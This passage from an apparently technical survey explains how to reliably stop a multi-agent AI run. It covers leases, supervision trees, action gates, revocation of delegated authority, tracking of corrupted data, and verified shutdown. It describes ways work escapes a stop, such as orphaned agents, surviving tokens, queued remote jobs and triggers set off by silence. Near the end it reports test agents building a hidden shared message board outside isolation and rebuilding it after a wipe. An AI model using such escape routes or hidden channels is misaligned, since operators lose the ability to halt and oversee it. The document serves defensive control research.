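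*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) applies leases to what agents may do rather than to their processes. Each lease names an agent, a task, permissions, a budget and an expiry time. It ends when the task finishes, the time or budget runs out, the agent fails to report on schedule that it is still running, or someone orders a halt. Ordinary code, not a model, checks the lease before accepting an agent's change to shared records. If every significant action passes through this check and nobody can forge a lease, revoking all leases and issuing no new ones prevents further changes. Zhu acknowledges that a shared password or a tool that bypasses the check would defeat the scheme. He has built a prototype but run only small tests.

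Withholding real credentials from agents could keep them from bypassing the check. *Turn* (Kizito, 2026) describes a programming language in which an agent holds only an opaque handle, and the host program attaches the actual credential to each request. Kizito uses this design to keep the model from leaking secrets, but the host could also refuse to attach the credential once a lease had expired.

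Leases have a price, because healthy agents stop if the controller is down for too long. If the guard renews the lease three times in each lease period, the choice of length has these effects:

| Lease length | Time between renewals | Longest a cut-off branch keeps working | Shortest controller outage that can stop healthy agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 5 s | 15 s | 10 s |
| 60 s | 20 s | 60 s | 40 s |
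| 10 min | 3 min 20 s | 10 min | 6 min 40 s |

The guard could soften this by freezing the branch when the lease expires and killing it only after a longer wait. If the controller came back in time, the agents could continue. While frozen, they could not act, but their network connections might time out and they might hold locks that other programs need.

A second controller could take over if the first failed, but both would have to use the same record of stops. Otherwise the second might renew the lease of a branch that the first had stopped. Zhu's control program keeps its own copy of the active leases and the stop switch, so it can still revoke leases when the main record system is down.

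### Who may stop which branch

If any agent could stop any other, one confused or hijacked agent could end the whole run. A simple rule would let agents stop only themselves and their descendants, while the operator could stop anything. Nous Research's interface restricts instructions in a similar way, ignoring those sent to a subagent that belongs to another parent session.

Zhu has a more detailed scheme. In his framework, operators are agents that do the work, reviewers are agents that approve changes, and supervisors are agents that inspect the others. Unlike OTP's supervisors, these are all models:

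| What stops | Who may order it |
|---|---|
| one task | the agent doing it, or a supervisor |
| a group of agents | a reviewer, or an automatic trigger or person if the reviewer has failed |
| everything | a person |

A supervisor that halts a task can't decide what should replace it. Under this restriction, a mistaken halt mostly wastes time and leaves work unfinished, so it is reasonable to let more agents order a halt.

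If only a person can stop the whole run, a model can't stop it by mistake, but nobody may be awake when the run goes wrong. The budgets and expiry times in Zhu's leases provide some protection at night. A runtime without leases would also need an automatic trigger that stops the whole tree.

Permission to undo a stop matters as much. If the operator stops lead B, the orchestrator may find B's task unfinished and request a new lead. The controller should refuse until the operator, or someone with at least as much authority, lifts the stop. It should also refuse a lead that has a new name but the same task, which ordinary code can recognise only if the record includes an ID for each task.

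### Killing work in the middle of a change

In *Why Erlang's Supervision Trees Are the Missing Piece for AI Agents*, Setas describes a memory file that his eight agents share, with one record per line. If something interrupts a write in the middle of a line, the next agent can't read the file.

Setas changed the program to write each new version to a temporary file and then rename it over the old one. An interruption then leaves either the complete old file or the complete new one. The program also skips damaged lines when it loads the file, which keeps the agents working but loses the records on those lines.

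This technique protects a single file. If A2's migration runs as one database transaction, the database can similarly undo it when the connection closes. But a migration that uses several transactions, or also changes configuration files, can still stop between two steps that need to happen together.

Zhu requires a rule, set in advance, for whether to finish or cancel an unfinished tool call. For A2, the rule might be to cancel inside a transaction but finish a related group of steps. The grace period must then be long enough for the longest such group. The operator also needs a way to skip the grace period, because the migration itself may be the mistake, in which case finishing it would do more harm than leaving it half done.

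Services that several agents share should be outside the branches that use them. Sagents has a separate supervisor for shared file storage, so ending one agent doesn't take away files that others are using.

### Links and supervisors in existing agent runtimes

Most agent developers who copy OTP want their agents to recover from failures. Setas and Pan both recommend supervision trees for surviving crashes, and *Building Symphony*, a developer's account of that project, praises them for keeping agents running despite bugs. *Supervision Trees*, the guide to supervisors in Sage, a language for writing agents, has the same emphasis. Jido, an Elixir library, is one of the few projects that define what should happen to an agent's children when the agent dies.

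| Runtime | What happens when an agent dies | Purpose of its links or supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | linked agents receive a message | recovery |
| Sage | its supervisor may restart it | recovery |
| AlexClaw | other components keep running | recovery |
| Jido | its children shut down by default | both |
| Sagents | its subagents' supervisor restarts | both |
| Zhu's framework | other agents or a person arrange recovery | recovery; leases handle stopping |
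| cortexfs | the runtime cancels its children | stopping |

Turn's links resemble Erlang's, but they notify linked agents instead of terminating them. When an agent ends, the virtual machine puts a message with the exit reason in each linked agent's mailbox. Every agent therefore behaves like an Erlang process that traps exits, so A1 and A2 could survive a crash of lead A. Turn's scheduler also can't interrupt an agent until its current turn finishes or pauses. In Kizito's example, a committee chair uses the message to recover when one of two analysts crashes.

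By default, a Sage supervisor gives up after more than five restarts in 60 seconds. An agent that crashes every six seconds never exceeds Erlang's default limit but would exceed Sage's at its sixth crash, after about 36 seconds. But the guide lists only three ways for a supervised program to end: all its children finish, it exceeds the restart limit, or someone kills the process from outside. An operator who wanted to stop only branch A would need another mechanism.

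AlexClaw puts its main components side by side under one supervisor and runs all its workflows under a shared supervisor for background tasks. The developers chose this simple design for a single user's agent. The structure has no branch that an operator could stop to end one agent and everything that agent had started.

Jido's older documentation described a design in which each agent had its own supervisor and the children's lifetimes were tied to the parent's. In the current design, parents and children are siblings under one OTP supervisor, and Jido uses monitors to track which agent started which. A setting called `on_parent_death` determines whether a child stops (the default), continues silently, or continues and receives a message that it is now an orphan.

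This would carry a stop down the seven-agent tree, but with several exceptions:

- Agents in Jido report that they have finished by changing a status field, and their processes stay alive. An orchestrator that finishes its task therefore doesn't trigger `on_parent_death`, and its subagents can keep running.
- Whoever starts a child chooses its setting. If lead A starts A2 with `:continue`, A2 survives lead A.
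- Jido removes a child after an ordinary stop because children are `transient` by default. A programmer can make a child `permanent`, and it then comes back.
- A new parent can adopt an orphan. If the operator had stopped the old parent's branch, the adopted agent could escape the stop unless the runtime checked for it before the adoption.

Sagents gives each agent its own supervisor, with a second supervisor below it for subagents. The Sagents document *Agent Lifecycle Management* distinguishes cancelling an agent's current work from stopping its process. Stopping the process also saves the agent's state if the programmer has configured this. A later request can restart the agent from that state, so a lasting stop needs a mark that the program checks before restarting the agent.

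The project's lifecycle guide says that a supervisor restarts a crashed agent, but this contradicts the main documentation, which says that all children are `temporary` and don't restart automatically. The main documentation also says that an agent's crash restarts the supervisor of its subagents, which would end the subagents. In OTP, the crash of a `temporary` child wouldn't restart that supervisor. Developers who rely on a crash to stop subagents should test this by crashing an agent with running subagents and checking which processes survive.

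In Zhu's restart scheme, repeated failures move a problem up a level, as in OTP, from a temporary worker to its lead, then to a group of reviewers and finally to a person. His prototype allows three failures, though he doesn't recommend that number for every system. Since the lead and reviewers are models, this chain would be a poor route for a stop order. Zhu avoids this by having ordinary code revoke the leases. An agent without a lease may still run for a while and use tokens, but it can no longer change the shared records.

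### Agents that spend most of their time waiting

Setas counts Erlang's scheduler among its advantages for agents, because it can interrupt one agent's long calculation to let the others run. Fairer scheduling would probably do little for speed, though, since agents spend most of their time waiting for remote services. Kizito's measurements support this. In Turn, starting a process or sending a message takes about 2 microseconds, while a call to a model takes between 100 milliseconds and 5 seconds, more than 40,000 times as long.

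Erlang has little advantage over Python for stopping a waiting coroutine, because cancellation can end the coroutine during the wait. But cancellation can't end a Python function running on a worker thread, even if the function is only waiting.

Code that can't be interrupted can also matter when there are many agents, even if each one rarely runs it. Suppose each agent spends 2 percent of its time in such code, independently of the others. If a stop is sent at a random time, the probability that at least one of seven agents is running such code is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13 percent. The code usually finishes a moment later, but if it is stuck in an endless loop, a cooperative stop never takes effect.

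Erlang can end such a loop, unless the loop is in native code. The operating system can also end it, whatever the language, if each agent runs in its own operating-system process. Such a process uses far more memory than the roughly 2 kilobytes Setas gives for an Erlang process, which would matter with 100,000 agents but hardly with seven. It also takes longer to start, but the delay matters little when an agent waits seconds for each model reply.

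## What survives when every process is dead

After a structural stop, all seven agents and their tools have ended, and the controller lists subagent B1's remote job as unknown. If the job reaches the front of its queue an hour later, it runs on someone else's servers, using an access token that B1 attached, and writes its results to the operator's database. No process on the operator's machines takes part, so no supervisor, control group or container can prevent the write.

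### What a process tree doesn't contain

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve, pass on or use an agent's authority. A process is only one kind of carrier. The seven agents could leave behind several others:

| What survives | Example | Why it can still act |
|---|---|---|
| delegated credentials | the token that B1 attached to its job | services accept it until it expires or someone revokes it |
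| queued and scheduled work | B1's job, or a report that lead A scheduled for midnight | a program outside the tree starts it |
| remote tasks | an order that B2 handed to another company's agent | it runs under that company's runtime |
| saved instructions | a note in shared memory to finish the migration | a later agent may read the note and follow it |
| data that other agents have read | lead A's mistaken plan, now in the memory of an agent from another run | the reader acts on it with its own permissions |
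| jobs triggered by silence | a backup program that restarts the migration if A2 stops sending a regular signal | the stop itself sets it off |

The last example follows Lu (2026), whose *Safe AI Evaluation* describes such a trigger. Unlike a lease, which ends work when the signal stops, this job starts the backup program at that point, so killing A2 faster would only start the program sooner.

Revoking credentials resolves fewer of the cases in the table than one might expect. OAuth, a common standard for delegating access, lets a program revoke a particular token. But B1 may already have used its token to obtain another one. The queue may also have checked the token only when it accepted the job, so revoking the token later would not stop the job from running.

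An operator can try to find and cancel every surviving item, or can block them at the point where they would act. Blocking also works on items nobody has found, as long as they have to pass that point.

### A gate in front of every action

An effect gate is a component outside the agent that must admit each external action before it happens. Khan built one, called SoundGate, to close the gaps he had measured in agent frameworks. Before a tool sends an e-mail or captures a payment, it submits three things to the gate: the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs a person's approval. The tool goes ahead only if the gate replies with a release. The gate makes its checks in this order:

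1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action once, refuse.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The first check works whether or not any process has died. A Python function may keep running on a worker thread after it has been cancelled, but the gate will reject its database write. The second check prevents a repeated payment when a framework reruns a step, if the tool uses the same key both times.

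Most of Khan's tests with real models concern approval rather than cancellation. The 215 LangGraph runs in which an action took effect before a person had decided came from three of the four models he tried. He also ran the tests with the gate, and with GPT-4o in two other frameworks:

| Framework | Model | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | GPT-4o | 133 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
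| LangGraph | Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| LangGraph | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| LangGraph | DeepSeek | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | GPT-4o | 121 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| LangGraph.js | GPT-4o | 143 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

The rates without the gate depend on the model and the choice of tasks, so they don't predict how often this happens in ordinary use. The gate applies the same checks whatever the model requests, so its results don't depend on either. In Khan's scripted tests, it also blocked the late effects after cancellations and timeouts in all six frameworks. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, it added about a millisecond per write and refused no legitimate writes.

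All these results depend on every external action passing through the gate. The simplest way to arrange this is to wrap each tool in code that checks with the gate first. But if a developer forgets to wrap a tool, its actions bypass the gate and nobody notices. Khan therefore also used the Linux kernel to restrict the tools' processes so that the gate was the only network address they could reach. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error the first time somebody uses it. Network rules don't cover files or communication between programs on the same machine, so he added kernel rules for those. In his tests, a tool could bypass the gate through all three local channels he tried, and the added rules blocked all of them.

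A tool that can't reach the gate must also refuse to act. Khan confirmed that tools refused both when the gate had never started and when he killed it mid-session. The gate can save each cancellation to disk before confirming it, so that a restart doesn't reopen a cancelled run. As with leases, an outage stops healthy agents from acting too. The gate can contain bugs, but its core is small enough to check thoroughly. Khan's checks found two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice.

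SoundGate would not, by itself, have stopped B1's job. B1 submitted the job before the operator pressed Stop, so the gate released it, and Khan says the gate can't take back an action already in progress at an outside service. An hour later, the job writes to the database from a machine where no wrapper or kernel rule applies. A programmer could make that write go through the gate by giving the job no database credentials and having it return its results to a program on the operator's side, which would submit the write. The gate would then block the write, and the operator would lose only the computing time.

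The same limit applies over much shorter times. If A2's tool receives its release a millisecond before the operator presses Stop, the action may take effect just after. To prevent this, the service that carries out the action has to make the final check itself, as it commits the action.

### Retiring the authority behind a run

Zhu and Wang put the check there. What they retire is a "root", which here means an original grant of permission, such as the operator's approval of a task, rather than the top of a process tree. The permissions that agents pass to one another derive from one or more roots. Each root has a number, its epoch, which increases whenever someone retires the current grant. Suppose the seven agents work under epoch 7. To stop them, the protocol goes through these steps:

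1. **Retire the grant.** A durable record, the ledger, marks epoch 7 as over. Nobody can issue, pass on or widen a permission under it any more. The same step fixes the list of services involved and the list of messages already on their way between them.
2. **Find what depends on it.** The protocol identifies the tasks, tokens, timers and other carriers that are using permission from epoch 7.
3. **Block it at each service.** Each service installs a barrier that refuses any later action under epoch 7. For every relevant action that it accepted before the barrier, it then issues a receipt.
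4. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message has a unique ID and needs exactly one recorded ending: the receiving service accepted it, a barrier rejected it, or it expired.
5. **Combine the evidence.** Each service signs a report, and a verifier that is separate from the program running the shutdown combines the reports into a verdict.

Without step 4, two services could each correctly report that they had no work left while a message was still travelling between them, and that message would create new work when it arrived. A similar gap let a newly forked process escape Linux's kill file.

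The verifier returns one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| quiescent | every barrier is in place, and the evidence accounts for every carrier and message |
| not quiescent | something that depends on the old grant is known to be open, such as a pending task |
| indeterminate | evidence is missing or contradictory, and nothing is known to be open |

Neither a timeout nor an agent's claim to have stopped can turn the other two verdicts into "quiescent".

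Now suppose that B1's job starts sooner and writes its results in two batches, and that its requests to the database carry the epoch of the permission behind them. With invented times, the database would respond as follows:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | the operator stops the run, and the ledger retires epoch 7 | nobody can issue new permissions under it |
| 0.4 s | the job writes its first batch | the database accepts it, because it has no barrier yet |
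| 1 s | the database installs its barrier | it then issues a receipt for the first batch |
| 1 hour | the job tries to write its second batch | the database refuses |

The first batch lands after the operator has pressed Stop, but the verdict can't be "quiescent" until the barrier is in place and the receipt exists. That verdict means that the job can no longer use the retired grant to change anything, at least at the listed services. If the screen shows "Stopped" only after the verdict, no such change can follow the message. The job may still be running, and the first batch may not have been undone.

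### A worker shared by two runs

Zhu and Wang's main example shows why neither the usual signs of a stop nor a broader kill is enough. A remote worker serves run A, under root A, and run B, under root B. Run A has put a message in a durable queue and reserved something, such as a rented machine, with a provider. The operator then stops run A. The controller receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the run's original token and sees the local process exit. All three observations are correct, but the queue has already accepted the message, so the worker can still turn the reservation into a purchase.

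Killing the worker would prevent the purchase but also end run B's legitimate work. Leaving it alone might let run A's task continue just because the worker has a valid permission from root B. The protocol therefore records which permission each piece of work is using, and any others that would be sufficient on their own. Work that started under root A can continue only if root B alone would authorise it. The system must then switch it to root B's current grant in one atomic step, without changing what remains to be done. Work that needs permission from both roots can't continue once root A's grant is gone.

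Zhu and Wang tested an implementation in 17 scenarios and obtained the outcome they had registered for each one. No real provider was involved. The ledger was a local file, the worker was a child process, and the "actions" were records with no effect outside the test. Seven of the scenarios tested an action that the worker had already scheduled when the cancellation arrived:

| Response | The scheduled action |
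|---|---|
| cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | accepted in 2 of 2 scenarios |
| cancellation and a retired grant, but no barrier | accepted in 1 of 1 |
| cancellation, a retired grant and a barrier | refused in 2 of 2 |
| the same, followed by a restart of the ledger | refused in 1 of 1 |
| the same, with a second process that had opened the ledger before the stop | refused in 1 of 1 |

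The comparison supports the claim that the barrier caused the difference, since the worker had scheduled its action before the responses diverged. A separately written checker confirmed all 17 results and rejected all 44 records the researchers had deliberately falsified. But the researchers chose both the scenarios and the expected outcomes, so the results show that the program follows its design, not how often it would succeed in stopping agents that use commercial services.

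Zhu and Wang also prove that a "quiescent" verdict is never wrong under their assumptions, which are demanding. The list of services must be complete, and each service must enforce its barrier and keep exact records. Some services offer no reliable way to query, block or expire old work, so the verdict for them stays indeterminate. A better verifier couldn't change that, because such a service would look the same from outside whether or not it was still holding a delayed job.

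B1's queue may well be such a service, especially if B1 reached it through MCP or A2A, where cancellation is only a request. The Kubernetes finalizer on B1's pod would help only if the controller responsible for it had evidence that the job could no longer act. Otherwise the operator would still have to contact the queue's owner or make the database reject the job's token.

### Data that other agents have already read

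Retiring a grant doesn't affect an agent that acts on bad data under its own valid permissions. Zhan and colleagues measured this problem in a simulated smart-home service, using programmed agents instead of language models. A planner hands out a device schedule once at the start. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users' questions and switches a desk lamp on request. A separate automation agent operates two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule.

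The researchers corrupted one entry in the schedule and raised an alert, either before the assistant had read it or 15 seconds after the assistant had begun serving users. They then compared several responses, with five runs of each:

| Response to the alert | Wrong lamp commands after a late alert | Correct answers after an early alert | Correct answers after a late alert | Automation commands after a late alert |
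|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| block the faulty schedule at its source | 13 | 45 | 0 | 10 |
| stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| block all device commands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock, pausing affected agents | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, withdrawing selected permissions | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

Blocking the source after the late alert let through as many wrong commands as doing nothing, because by then the assistant had copied the faulty entry into its conversation memory, which influenced every later reply. Emptying a queue of pending commands would hardly have helped either, since in the researchers' other workflows agents had issued only 1 of the 76 preventable actions by the time of the late alert.

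Stopping the whole team blocked all 13 commands, but only by shutting down the assistant. After the early alert, this ended a working service, because blocking the source instead would have kept all 45 answers correct. After the late alert, the assistant would have given no more correct answers under any response. The automation agent wasn't part of the team and kept running unless the response blocked all device commands.

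To do better, a runtime needs a record of what each agent has read. In EdgeCitadel, Zhan and colleagues' runtime, a program on each machine handles every message, file and device command that passes between agents and the outside. Agents hold no device credentials, and a child agent's permissions never exceed its parent's. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, the runtime treats all of them as used.

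When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock, the controller above this runtime, follows the record forward to every agent the output may have influenced. It can pause those agents or withdraw only the permissions that could do harm, such as access to the lamp. When withdrawing permissions, it may at first block more than necessary, and it lifts the extra blocks only after every machine has confirmed and its log is up to date. A block also has to arrive before the action it should prevent. The first preventable lamp command came 7.6 seconds after the late alert, while a control message to the busiest machine sometimes took more than 2 seconds.

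The researchers also tested the idea with language models and real lamps. The agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby using a shared calendar with one corrupted booking, and the model that read the booking accepted it every time. With either form of Airlock, no wrong lamp command or room announcement took effect after the alert. When the corruption affected the whole plan, pausing the affected agents left all six of a user's questions unanswered, while withdrawing selected permissions let the assistant answer five correctly.

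In these comparisons, the researchers supplied correct alerts, but a real system would first have to detect the fault. Airlock also depends on timely records. When the researchers spread a workflow with 63 agents over 63 logical sites, the central controller fell up to 91 seconds behind, and 21 of 22 runs had wrong actions after the alert. Airlock did not report the fault as contained in any of the 22 runs, which is correct when the evidence is missing.

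The operator of the seven agents wants to stop the whole tree anyway, so a record like this would be most useful for finding agents in other runs that had read lead A's mistaken plan. The operator could then pause those agents or correct their memory, instead of stopping every run that shared a file with lead A.

### Shutting down in the right order and starting again

Lu's "coordinated shutdown", a design for environments in which researchers test advanced AI systems, covers most of what survives when a process tree is terminated. The environment records all work each agent starts, delegates or schedules, along with the permissions involved. To stop the agents, a controller uses these records to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The controller also disables any saved instructions or configuration changes that could restart the work. The agents must not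 be able to alter the records or the controls.

If a job starts when an agent's signal goes missing, the controller has to disable that job before it stops the agent. If a service depends on the signal and must keep operating, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops. In the stop procedure for the seven agents, this step comes after the controller has refused new work and before it signals any agent. If the controller has no record of the trigger, stopping the agent will set off the job. An effect gate could still refuse the job's actions if they pass through the gate under the name of the cancelled run.

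Once the shutdown controller has finished, an independent verifier looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. The verifier can be a simple program, because checking whether a process is running doesn't require understanding what the agent was trying to do. Neither the agents nor the controller can change the verifier's criteria or evidence. Lu has verification follow an emergency shutdown to avoid delaying it.

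The verifier should check more than the controller's own list. If B1's job is missing from that list, the controller won't cancel it, and a verifier reading the same list won't find it. The verifier could instead query the queue and the credential issuer for anything they still hold for the run. Lu proposes an architecture but reports no experiment, and acknowledges that it needs reliable records and services that support cancellation. If the records are incomplete, a shutdown may also interrupt unrelated tasks. A shutdown can't necessarily undo a change that an agent has already made to another organisation's system.

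Before testing resumes, Lu requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved state the next run will use. A July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face shows why. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary of the published reports, agents that should have worked in isolation during OpenAI's security tests had built a shared message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the board's storage, but within two days newly started agents had built another board.

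The new agents need not have been left over from the halted runs, because even after a complete stop, a new run with the same model, instructions and access can repeat the behaviour. In the seven-agent example, the operator should keep the task stopped until someone has found out why the orchestrator misread it and changed what the next orchestrator starts with.
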